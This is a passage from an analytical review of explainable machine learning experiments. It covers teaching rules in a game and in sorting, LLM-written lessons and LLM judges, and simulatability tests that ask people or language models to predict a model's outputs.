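The researchers left out the best and worst players based on scores from before the training, so the explanations could not have influenced who was in the analysis. However, the selection limits the result to middling players. The researchers also had to choose a cut-off, and a different one might have given different p-values.

The statistics are a bigger worry. With 29 people per group, an effect must be at least about three quarters of a standard deviation for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and that is a large effect to expect from nine training examples. The researchers also tested three kinds of position, and a standard correction for three tests would require p below about 0.017. The two-move result, at p = 0.028, does not meet that threshold. The only evidence for the one-move prediction is that these small groups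 did not differ significantly.

The student sample adds almost no evidence. Thirteen people from a Cognitive Systems course at the University of Bamberg took part, and some others left during the experiment, which made the groups uneven. The same selection on earlier scores left two self-learners and seven students who received explanations. Ai and colleagues cite the students' scores as well as the crowdworkers' when they conclude that the three-move rule did harm, but their other statement, that they observed no explanatory effect in the student sample, is safer.

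The researchers set the limits of two and four clauses after seeing the written descriptions, by counting how many of the conditions about pairs people mentioned. The full three-move rule has four such conditions. Few crowdworkers mentioned more than one, and few students more than two, which the researchers translated into limits of two clauses for crowdworkers and four for students. They then used these limits to explain the scores from the same experiment. The reasoning isn't strictly circular, because the crowdworkers who wrote descriptions were not the sub-sample of 58. But a real test would fix a group's limit first and then predict which new rules will harm that group. It would also include rules of three, five and six clauses, because any limit from two to six would fit the crowdworkers' results equally well.

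Written descriptions may be a poor guide to what people understand. The researchers graded them by how closely they matched MIPlain's rules, so someone who won by looking ahead would get a low grade for a good method. Nobody in either population gave a high-quality description of a three-move win, but among the students with explanations, 14 of the 19 three-move answers chosen for description were correct.

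The researchers' suggestion that a correct rule might do harm because people learned only part of it is more plausible. In the example above, a player who remembers only "make one pair" has no reason to prefer the centre, which wins, to the opposite corner, which draws. A self-learner with no rule to follow might have looked ahead and seen the difference. In a roughly similar case from the paper, a participant could have won at once by completing an island but instead blocked the opponent from taking another. Blocking is part of good play in the longer wins, so the participant may have misapplied part of the lesson, though a single move could also be a slip.

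Fatigue might also explain the lower scores. The explained group had more to read and look at, and no group received equally long but useless material for comparison. If the extra reading tired people, their scores might have fallen most on the hardest questions whatever the text contained. The gain on two-move wins counts against this, since tired people should have done worse there too, but it doesn't rule it out.

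These doubts don't affect the correctness of the rules. MIPlain's program was right for every position of the kinds tested, and participants never had to decide whether to accept a machine's answer. So if the harm is real, overreliance on a faulty system cannot have caused it.

### One explanation, different readers

The window implies that whether a rule helps or harms depends on who is learning it, because *n* is a property of the group of people, not the rule. The three-move rule should harm people who can take in only two clauses. The conjecture doesn't predict harm for people who can take in seven, and the rule might well help them, since it takes less work to apply than a search. The Island Game experiment did not test this. It found a difference between two rules in one population, and both estimated limits were below seven.

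Research on teaching offers better evidence that readers differ in this way, a finding known as the *expertise reversal effect*. Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment by Oksa and colleagues in which people read extracts from Shakespeare's plays, either alone or with a line-by-line modern translation and explanatory notes. Novices learned more with the notes, but Shakespeare experts learned more without them. The eLearning Coach reports that a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with 5,924 participants, found the effect robust across many contexts. However, giving help to novices makes more difference than withholding it from experts.

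In these experiments the people at risk are experts, who have to read through material they don't need, while in the cognitive window they are people who cannot hold the whole rule in mind. An explanation could therefore fail to help both people who already know the material and people who can't take it in. The three early trials with ordinary noughts and crosses may be an example, if the researchers are right that the adults already knew the game and the children could not absorb the lesson.

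If the same true explanation helps some people and harms others, researchers can certify a learned program as ultra-strong only for a specified group of people. They would also have to specify the group in advance, because otherwise a developer whose explanation failed with one group could keep trying others until it passed. An average over a mixed group can hide these differences. If an explanation raises the scores of half the users by eight points and lowers those of the other half by eight, a trial that pools them will find no effect, and the designer may conclude that the explanation is harmless. To find the split, the trial has to compare the explanation's effects in the two halves, which takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

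Michie's standard concerns only what readers can do afterwards, so a correct explanation that confuses them can fail it. One could object that a valid proof doesn't become a bad proof because a first-year student gets lost in it. That seems right about the proof, but correctness needs a separate test.

The objection is stronger when applied to time. Participants saw only three explained examples of a three-move win before the test. Someone who has learned part of a rule may well play worse than someone who has never heard of it, then better after learning the rest. If so, whether an explanation helps or hurts depends on how long people study as well as on who they are, and a single test straight after training could catch them at their worst. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching long rules in smaller steps, starting with easy sub-goals, and they later tested this idea with lessons on sorting.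 When people will see an explanation more than once, experimenters could also repeat the test after more practice. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* recommends that teachers start a unit with questions that show what each pupil already knows, then give beginners more structure and experts less. The 15 questions before training in the Island Game could have been used this way, but the researchers used them to decide whom to analyse, and everyone in the explained group received the same explanations.

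## Sorting and circuit faults: the order of lessons and explanations written by language models

If a correct rule can do harm because people take in only part of it, teaching the parts first ought to help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on sorting, which has an obvious part to teach first. People who learned that part first sorted better, though the evidence is weaker than the published p-value suggests. Explanations of that part made no detectable difference. Ai's group later had language models write explanations for a different task, and those didn't raise scores either.

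### A lesson in two parts

The part is *merging*, which means combining two lists that are already in order. Only the first remaining item of either list can come next. Someone merging 4, 6 with 2, 5 compares 4 with 2 and takes the 2, compares 4 with 5 and takes the 4, compares 6 with 5 and takes the 5, then adds the 6 without comparing anything. *Merge sort* turns this into a way of sorting any list. It treats every item as a list of one and keeps merging lists until one is left:

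- 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1
- 4, 6 | 2, 5 | 1, 3
- 2, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 3
- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6

Merge sort is a *divide-and-conquer* method, which solves a large problem by solving smaller versions of it. On long lists it needs far fewer comparisons than insertion sort, which many people used in pilot trials. Insertion sort puts each new item into its place in a sorted row, as card players often do with their cards.

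A version of Metagol learned both merging and sorting from examples. It needed five clauses to define sorting from scratch, but only three once it could use its own definition of merging. Ai and colleagues expected people to benefit similarly, and they adapted the counting argument behind the cognitive window to show why. Sorting from scratch takes five clauses and six predicates, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. Sorting with merging already learned takes three clauses and eight predicates, which gives 8³ = 512. A learner with fewer candidates to search should find the right one more easily, although this count leaves out the work of learning merging first.

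Crowdworkers sorted pieces of fruit by weight. They couldn't see the weights, but a balance scale on the screen showed which of two fruits was heavier. One cartoon robot taught merging and another taught sorting, and everyone saw a note at the start saying that the two lessons were connected. Half the participants learned merging first and half sorting first.

Half of each group also saw explanations during the merging lesson. These were pictures and short captions, based on Metagol's rules, that showed which fruits to compare and which to put down next. The others found out only whether their answers were right. Nobody received an explanation of sorting, because it would have introduced merging too early to the people who started with sorting. Everyone finished with a sorting test of eight lists, each with six to ten fruits.

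The main analysis covers 79 of the 124 participants, in three groups of 20 and one of 19. These 79 had all scored within one standard deviation of the average on a set of abstract visual puzzles at the start. The puzzles were unrelated to sorting, so they gave no one early practice at it.

### Scoring a sorted list

A list with one fruit out of place is better than a jumble, so the researchers wanted a score that gives partial credit. They used Spearman's rank correlation. If the fruits are numbered from lightest to heaviest, it is

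*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

where *n* is the number of fruits and *d* is the difference between the number in each place and the number that belongs there. A perfect answer gives 1 and an exactly reversed one gives −1. Someone who reverses the list has probably sorted it properly and forgotten which end to start from, so the researchers drop the minus sign from negative values and halve them. They illustrate the score with two answers:

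| Answer | Values of *d* | Σ*d*² | *ρ* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 3, −1, −1, −1 | 12 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 | 3, 4, 2, −2, −2, −5 | 62 | −0.771 | 0.386 |

The first answer has only the heaviest fruit in the wrong place, yet it loses a third of the marks. The second is mostly backwards but still gets more than a third of the marks. A person who arranged the fruit at random would average roughly 0.2 to 0.3, because the scoring gives credit for reversed lists.

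The score also doesn't depend on how many comparisons a person makes. A slow method that produces the right order gets full marks, so an efficient method can raise the score only by leaving fewer chances to make a mistake.

### What order and explanations did

People who learned merging first scored higher on the sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and no significant interaction with the order of the lessons.

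For each group, Ai and colleagues report how common one sorting method was and the average scores with and without it. The average sorting score of each group follows from these figures, to within rounding:

| | With explanations of merging | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Sorting first | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Learning merging first improved performance by about 0.09. The group that learned merging first and had no explanations did best. Its lead over the group with explanations could be due to chance, but the comparison gives no sign that the explanations helped.

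The p-value for order is probably too small. Each person sorted eight lists, and the published averages and standard deviations reproduce the F of 10.4 almost exactly if all 632 answers are treated as independent. They aren't, since some people are better at sorting than others. If two answers by the same person have a correlation of even 0.25, the effect would fall just short of significance at the 5% level in an analysis that allowed for it.

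The order of the lessons also changed how recently people had practised sorting before the test. Those who learned merging first went from the sorting lesson to the sorting test with only a minute's rest. Those who learned sorting first had the merging lesson in between, so they may have forgotten more. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such effects are hard to eliminate, but think the changes they saw in people's sorting methods go beyond differences in recall. Giving the people who learned merging first an unrelated task of equal length before the final test would have been a useful control.

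Ai and colleagues had predicted that explanations would not improve merging, because Metagol's rule for merging was already the simplest program for the job, so applying it would take no less work than solving the problem directly. They count the lack of an effect as confirmation. However, with about 40 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.63 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

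### Whether people rediscovered an algorithm

Ai and colleagues also conclude that learning in the right order led people to rediscover divide-and-conquer methods. They identified each person's method by matching the sequence of weighings against those of 24 sorting programs. In the group that learned merging first without explanations, two of the 20 people used something like merge sort at least once in training, and nine did so in the test (p = 0.016). In the group that learned merging first with explanations, the number using something like quick sort rose from seven to 13 (p = 0.031). Quick sort picks one item, divides the rest into lighter and heavier piles, and sorts each pile the same way.

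Counting people who used a method "at least once" exaggerates the change, because the test had eight lists and training had four. As a share of all answers, merge sort rose from 2.5% to 10%, which is more than the extra lists can explain. Quick sort rose only from 17.5% to about 24%. The researchers also examined other methods in each group and presented the most striking changes.

A few people with no programming background seem to have used merging in a way nobody had taught them, but most of them had not seen the explanations. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, only 2.5% of test answers resembled merge sort.

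The evidence for the explanations comes from answers that resembled quick sort. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, these answers averaged 0.83 and other answers 0.73 (p = 0.043). That p-value appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the published figures gives about 0.08, without adjusting for repeated answers by the same person. The group that learned in the same order without explanations also averaged 0.83 across all its methods, so the people who adopted quick sort after seeing explanations did no better than that group.

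### Finding a faulty gate

In these experiments, people wrote the caption templates by hand, leaving gaps for details from the learned rules. Each new subject would need new templates, which take an expert's time to write. In a trial published in 2025, Ai's group instead used language models to turn the rules into prose. The trial aimed to teach participants to choose the most informative test.

Participants saw a diagram of a circuit, in which power flows along arrows from a battery through numbered gates to a lightbulb. One gate is faulty, so the bulb is dark. A test feeds extra power into one of the cables. In a simple circuit, the bulb lights up if the fault is before that cable and stays dark if the fault is after it.

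Suppose one of eight gates in a row is faulty, and it could be any of them. Feeding in power between gates 4 and 5 narrows the fault to four gates, whatever the result. A second test narrows it to two, and a third finds it. Feeding in power just after gate 1 finds the fault one time in eight, but otherwise leaves seven gates to check. Someone who works along the row in this way needs 4.4 tests on average and sometimes seven.

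The researchers scored each choice by how much it reduces uncertainty, in bits:

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

Here *p* is the share of suspects on one side of the split. For eight suspects, the possible splits score as follows:

| Split | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 |

When no available test splits the suspects evenly, the best one still gets full marks. Even someone who always chose a two-and-six split would average 0.81, which leaves little room for a better strategy to score higher.

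Branches make the problem harder. Suppose an extra cable runs from gate 2 straight to gate 7, and gate 7 works only if both of its inputs have power. A fault in gate 1 or 2 now also cuts power to the extra cable. Feeding in power between gates 4 and 5 therefore lights the bulb only if the fault is in gate 3 or 4, a split of two and six. The best test is now to feed in power between gates 6 and 7, which lights the bulb if the fault is in gate 3, 4, 5 or 6. To find this test, people have to count the gates whose *every* route to the bulb runs through the test point, instead of simply counting the gates before it.

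### From learned rules to prose

An inductive logic programming system called Hopper learned this strategy in five steps, each of which uses earlier ones. It learned which gates reach the bulb only through a given point, how a test divides the gates into two groups, how large the groups are, which division is most balanced, and which test produces that division. Language models then did three jobs:

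1. Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder2 15B translated Hopper's Prolog rules into plain English.
2. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned the translations into lessons for people with no programming background.
3. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini acted as LLM judges and scored the lessons from 1 to 10. The researchers included o3-mini, which had written none of the lessons, in case the other two favoured their own work.

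All five models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind the current generation.

The judges received a short reference answer written by a human expert and instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. None of these criteria penalizes a long text. The researchers also ran the pipeline on the Island Game and on merging, and the judges scored its text well above the handwritten captions from those experiments (p < 0.001). That comparison puts the captions at a disadvantage because people wrote them to accompany pictures, and a caption like "Not enough pair(s)" means little without the board.

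### The trial with people

The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who averaged more than two minutes per question. That left 40 self-learners, 62 people who read lessons from the pipeline, and 42 who read the experts' short texts. Everyone did three exercises on circuits and received visual feedback, with extra highlighting for the two groups that read explanations. The test covered circuits and two subjects the lessons hadn't mentioned, water flow and searching a list, where halving the possibilities is also the best strategy.

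The researchers had preregistered their main analysis, which means that they committed to it in advance. It found no significant difference between the three groups in any subject:

| Subject | Test statistic, H(2) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 2.28 | 0.32 |
| Water flow | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| List search | 1.77 | 0.41 |

So the trial gives no evidence that the pipeline's lessons met Michie's criterion, and over the whole sample the experts' texts didn't demonstrably meet it either. The trial could still have missed a moderate effect, since a direct comparison of self-learners with the pipeline group would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.57 standard deviations.

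The researchers mainly blame the complexity of the pipeline's text. For the third exercise, on choosing a test, the expert used 38 words, ending with the advice to "choose the test, for which the smaller group is largest". The pipeline used about 320 words and introduced four named strategies, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", which readers have to learn before they can apply them. It invented these names because the researchers' instructions required a new name for each relevant rule. A current model given the same instructions would presumably invent names too.

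The pipeline's text for the second exercise also contains a mistake. In the row of eight gates, power enters between gates 4 and 5, and gates 5 to 8 get all their power from the test point, C. The lesson correctly counts these gates as working if the bulb lights up, but it describes the remaining gates as possibly faulty "regardless of C's test outcome". If the bulb stays dark, gates 1 to 4 can be ruled out as faulty, as the instructions for the exercise had explained. Readers of the pipeline's text therefore faced both a contradiction and a long explanation, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. A corrected version cut to 40 words would be a good test of how much the length matters.

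### People who started well

After the preregistered analysis, the researchers looked for subgroups in which explanations had helped. Exploratory results like these can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it, because a search through enough subgroups will usually find an apparent benefit by chance.

They divided people by their score on the first question into a higher group of 56 and a lower group of 88. In the higher group, people with the expert text did better on circuits than self-learners (*d* = 1.08, adjusted p = 0.046), where *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations. They also did better than people with the pipeline text (*d* = 0.97, adjusted p = 0.038). People with the pipeline text did not differ significantly from self-learners (p = 0.75).

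These results are compatible with the preregistered ones. If the expert text helped the high starters by about one standard deviation and had no effect on everyone else, the effect over the whole sample would be around 0.4, which the trial would probably have missed. But with 56 people in three groups, there were fewer than 20 per group, and only a large estimate can reach significance in groups that small. The true effect, if there is one, is therefore probably well below 1.08.

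For the other two subjects, the researchers had to narrow the subgroup further to find an advantage. On list search, the expert text helped high starters who spent longer reading (d = 1.35 against self-learning). On water flow, it helped high starters who read quickly, and only on difficult questions (d = 1.26, adjusted p = 0.052). It is hard to see why slow reading would matter for one subject and fast reading for the other.

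The circuits result is still worth retesting because it goes against the usual pattern in research on teaching, where novices gain most from extra help. However, even the participants who started with high scores were presumably new to the task. Perhaps a short text helps only people who already understand enough of the problem to apply it.

### What LLM judges reward

The pipeline's text scored well with LLM judges but gave people no measurable advantage over studying without any explanation. The researchers call this a systematic gap, which is a strong term for a result from one trial with one set of lessons. A test of how well judges' scores predict learning would give people many explanations with different scores and measure whether the higher-scoring ones teach more. The judges also used the expert texts as reference answers, so their scores don't directly compare those texts with the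 pipeline's.

More direct evidence that the judges missed errors comes from an explanation by DeepSeek R1. When asked for a strategy without being shown Hopper's rules, it proposed counting the gates before and after each test point on the path to the bulb, then choosing the point nearest the middle. In the circuit with the extra cable, this method leads to the test between gates 4 and 5, which splits the suspects two and six when an even split is available. DeepSeek R1 scored this explanation 8 out of 10, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it 6, and o3-mini gave it 9, although all three had a correct answer to compare it with.

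LLM judges can predict fairly well how people will *rate* a text, but they seem to be weaker at judging length. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared three LLM judges with 12 people on explanations of software failures. The judges were a reasonable substitute for people in assessing whether an explanation identified the cause and pointed to a fix, but they rated about 90% of explanations as brief enough, while people passed 58%. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) lists a preference for longer outputs among the known biases of LLM judges, and reports that its own judge was less discerning than expert teachers in assessing classroom activities.

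Even agreement with human ratings would not meet Michie's standard, which depends on performance. High scores for explanations that learners write themselves would not meet it either. *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) reports a calculus experiment with 92 people, some of whom wrote their own explanations and received feedback from a language model. On problems that did not give enough information to solve, their explanations scored about 12 percentage points higher than those of a control group. But these learners were not significantly better at choosing the right answer to those problems, and post-test scores did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the learners who wrote explanations had done substantially fewer practice problems in the same hour.

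Researchers also use LLM judges in place of people in tests of simulatability, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, concludes that only controlled assessment measures learning. It also warns that developers can train a tutor to score higher without improving what pupils learn. If the score came from a judge that rewards depth and detail, training would probably make the lessons even longer.

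## Predicting what a model will do

In tests of simulatability, people have to predict a model's output, including its mistakes, whereas the right answers in the Island Game, the sorting test and the circuit puzzles didn't depend on any model's output. Simulatability tests come in two kinds.

In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output on a new input. For example, they might study whether a model classed each of 16 film reviews as positive or negative, then predict how it will class another review. In *counterfactual simulation*, people see an input with the model's output and predict what the model will do after the input is edited. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give the example of a review that their model classed as positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." A program edited the review to read, in odd English, "Mostly just bothers,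 but looks a funny moment or two." People had to predict whether the model would still class it as positive, which it did.

An explanation can easily give away the answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes forward simulation as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. If the explanation is of the output people have to predict, they may only need to read the answer from it. LIME, a popular method that lists the words or facts that counted most towards an output, also gives an estimate of that output. Hase and Bansal therefore gave people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another.

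### Why the test needs the model's mistakes

People can also score well by knowing the subject and nothing about the model. Hase and Bansal's model classified about 81% of reviews correctly, so on an ordinary sample, someone who could tell every positive review from every negative one would predict the model's answer about 81% of the time.

Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing test items so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who always gives the true answer then scores only 50%, and can do better only by anticipating some of the model's mistakes. In the counterfactual test, they also chose edits so that half of them changed the model's output, so people could not succeed by always predicting "no change".

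The test is artificial because the model is wrong in half of the cases, while a user would see a mistake about one time in five. The score therefore doesn't estimate how often people would predict the model correctly in everyday use, but it is a better measure of whether they know anything specific to the model.

### Five methods on reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two models. One model classified film reviews, and the other used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some came back to try another method, and after exclusions 39 complete or partial tests remained, about four for each combination of method and data.

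In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the effect of each edit before and after seeing an explanation of the original output. Before seeing explanations, their accuracy averaged 63% on reviews and 71% on incomes. The table shows the change afterwards, in percentage points. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

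| Method | What people saw | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The five words or facts that counted most, with weights | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | Words or facts that, if present, almost guarantee the output | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | Small edits that end by changing the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
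| Prototype | The most similar known example and what makes it similar | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | A combination of all four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the changes in bold were statistically significant: LIME on incomes (p = 0.014) and Prototype on edited inputs (p = 0.032). Neither result is very secure, because the table holds 20 comparisons and a standard correction for even ten would require p below 0.005. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but nobody went through both rounds without explanations, so people may have gained something from studying the examples again or having a second try at the same questions.

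The null results are no more reliable. Most of the confidence intervals extend about ten points on either side of the estimate, so several of the methods could have had a substantial benefit that the experiment did not detect, as Hase and Bansal acknowledge.

They also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. The ratings had no detectable relationship with the accuracy of people's predictions. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The relationship could still be useful, since five points for each step would add up across a seven-point scale. But people rated the composite explanations among the best for both kinds of data, even though those explanations had no clear effect on their predictions.

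One failure suggests why it is hard to predict the effect of an edit. The model classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor picked out the word "bittersweet" as enough for that verdict. The edited version replaced it with "teary" and made two other changes, which turned the verdict negative. Anchor's rule might have been correct, but it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no information about what would happen without the word. After seeing explanations, 7 of 13 people predicted the new verdict correctly, and no method improved on the scores from before the explanations.

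### Letting people experiment on the model

Sixteen examples may be too few to learn from, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had studied. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave participants much more to learn from. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify about 60% of such reviews correctly, and the models almost 90%, so participants could not predict the models well just by judging the reviews themselves.

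For each review, participants guessed the model's verdict and then had up to three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that verdict. They had to keep the reviewer's opinion of the hotel but could, for example, change "My husband and I" to "We". The model's verdict and confidence updated as they typed. In training, some groups also saw highlights on the words that mattered most. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews. With 30 reviews and an average of 7.5 edits per review, a participant saw the model's output on about 225 texts in 90 minutes.

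The study had 173 participants, with about 25 in each group. One of the models was linear, about as simple as a text classifier can be. It adds up a weight for each word in the review and compares the total with a threshold. People who saw the weights as highlights predicted this model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who did not. The difference was not significant, and both groups did little better than guessing.

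The scoring may have hidden some of the benefit, because the researchers pooled guesses from the whole session, including those made before people had seen many explanations. Even so, people couldn't use a linear model's weights to predict its verdicts, although the weights fully describe what the model does. They would have had to add up the weights of every word in a review, and they had never seen or could not remember most of those weights. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations, such as the one between mentions of family and the verdict "fake", without learning how the model combines them.

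Knowing a few associations between words and verdicts can be enough to edit a review so that a model reverses its verdict. The other model was BERT, a neural network far more complicated than the linear one. Neither LIME nor another standard method helped people edit its inputs. The researchers then trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and showed people its weights along with the 20 words that pointed most strongly towards each verdict. When tested without these aids, people who had seen them reversed BERT's verdict on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had explanations. They were no better at predicting BERT's verdicts, at 55.7% against 57.1%.

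So people can learn to push a model's output in a chosen direction even when they can't predict its original output. If Arora and colleagues had measured only prediction, they would have concluded that the word lists were useless. But the lists were the most useful explanation in the study for someone who wants to find a model's weaknesses or evade a filter for fake reviews.

### Language models' accounts of themselves

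A language model can explain its own answer in words that people can read without training in statistics. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether such explanations help people correctly predict the model's answers to other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, that answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers questions.

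In one real case, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. But it answered "no" when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there.

Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers discarded questions for which it did not. The score was

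*precision = questions on which the model gave the implied answer ÷ questions with an implied answer*

A narrow explanation can be precise but almost useless, because it implies answers to very few questions. The researchers therefore also measured *generality*, which is how much those questions differ from one another. Precision and generality were almost unrelated.

On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, both now several generations old. Precision was similar whether the model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. How sensible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision (about 0.02). Chen and colleagues warn that training models to write explanations people approve of may therefore not make the explanations more precise.

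These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because no comparison group saw the question and answer without the explanation. Random guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions, and a well-informed person might do much better. The researchers did show that an explanation's content matters, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when they forced the model to justify an answer it had not chosen. But this compares normal explanations with deliberately bad ones, rather than with no explanation.

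*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, compares people's predictions with and without explanations. Twenty-eight student volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They later did the same with GPT-4's explanation in view. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

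The gain is about 15 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, and some of it could come from doing a similar task twice. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy is too strong for the human results, because accuracy fell slightly on follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5 and did not change on those written by Llama-3.3.

People did worst when a follow-up changed a condition that the original answer had depended on. They predicted 36% of these answers correctly without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The difficulty is similar to the one with "bittersweet". GPT-4's explanation gave reasons for its first answer but often didn't mention the condition that the new question changed. Explanations also misled some people who had been right without them. In one case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers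 with more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that it would class police work as dangerous.

The study also used two language models as predictors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, and their gains look far larger. Averaged over all the explanations, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. However, the models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. People always had to choose. A typical result for GPT-3.5 shows how much this matters:

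| GPT-3.5 predicting GPT-4 | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it guessed | 57% | 91% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84% | 88% |
| Overall accuracy, with refusals counted as wrong | 48% | 81% |

If GPT-3.5's accuracy when guessing had stayed at 84%, the extra guesses would have raised the overall score to 77%. So most of the 33-point gain comes from guessing more often, and very little from guessing more accurately.

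### Replacing the people with language models

Cost is the main reason for using language models as predictors. Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

ConSim tests explanations made of *concepts*, which are patterns in a model's internal activity. Each concept appears as a list of words that activate it strongly. For a model that identifies people's professions from short biographies, one concept might be "teeth, dentistry, board-certified". A language model, called the *simulator*, takes the place of a human participant. It reads a description of the task, sees examples with and without explanations, and predicts the explained model's outputs on new texts.

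The simulators ranked the concept-extraction methods fairly consistently, and two of Google's Gemini models produced rankings similar to GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini generally did worse with explanations from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, than with no explanation. Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

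They also found a problem with the test. When the simulator was given the real class names, such as "surgeon" and "dentist", explanations made no detectable difference. They suspected that it was inferring the profession without using the concepts. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", the explanations did make a difference.

In September 2026, members of the same group published a critical re-examination, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the test with four newer simulators and two more kinds of explanation: the importance of individual words, and reasons written by a language model. With real class names, three of the four simulators gained a little from explanations, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern.

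Simulators that received only the class names and a description of the task, with no examples of the model's behaviour, correctly predicted more than 70% of the model's answers on several datasets. The model was wrong on half the test items, so a simulator that always gave the right answer would score only 50%. To score above 70%, the simulators must also have matched more than 40% of the model's mistakes.

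Hase and Bansal's safeguard of including the model's mistakes stops people from succeeding just because they know the subject, but it works less well when the predictor tends to make the same mistakes as the model. Two language models may well be misled by the same texts, for example because they learned from similar data. If so, one can predict the other's errors without having learned anything from the explanation.

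In one comparison, two methods picked out different concepts as the best for distinguishing dentists. One concept was an informative list about dentistry, and the other was a list about scholarship and professors, which counted against "dentist". The simulator's average score was 71.2% with each method. Telling simulators explicitly to imitate the model generally lowered their scores.

Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation, whose only concepts were the class names, and it outscored every real method. For a text that the model had assigned to Class_0, it might give the concept "surgeon". This contains no information about how the model recognises surgeons, but it reveals what Class_0 means, and the simulator can then recognise surgeons on its own.

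An automated test therefore needs at least two extra conditions, one in which the same simulator gets no explanation and one in which it gets an explanation that only gives away the labels. Poché and colleagues also recommend unfamiliar or difficult tasks, several simulators, and extra examples of the model's errors. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently. A more capable simulator might be better at imitating another model instead of giving its own answer, but it would also solve more of the tasks easily without help.

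Even a well-controlled gain would show only that the explanation helped a language model. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other when judging what an explanation implied. But in the January 2026 study, where the task was to predict GPT-4's answers, GPT-3.5 matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would agree half the time. Testing with a simulator can also miss explanations that would help people. A list of words about dentistry adds little for a simulator that already has information about what dentists do, but it might teach a person that the model relies on the letters "D.D.S." Simulators may be useful for choosing which explanations to try on people, but a trial with people is still needed to determine whether those explanations meet Michie's standard.

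### Whether prediction measures faithfulness

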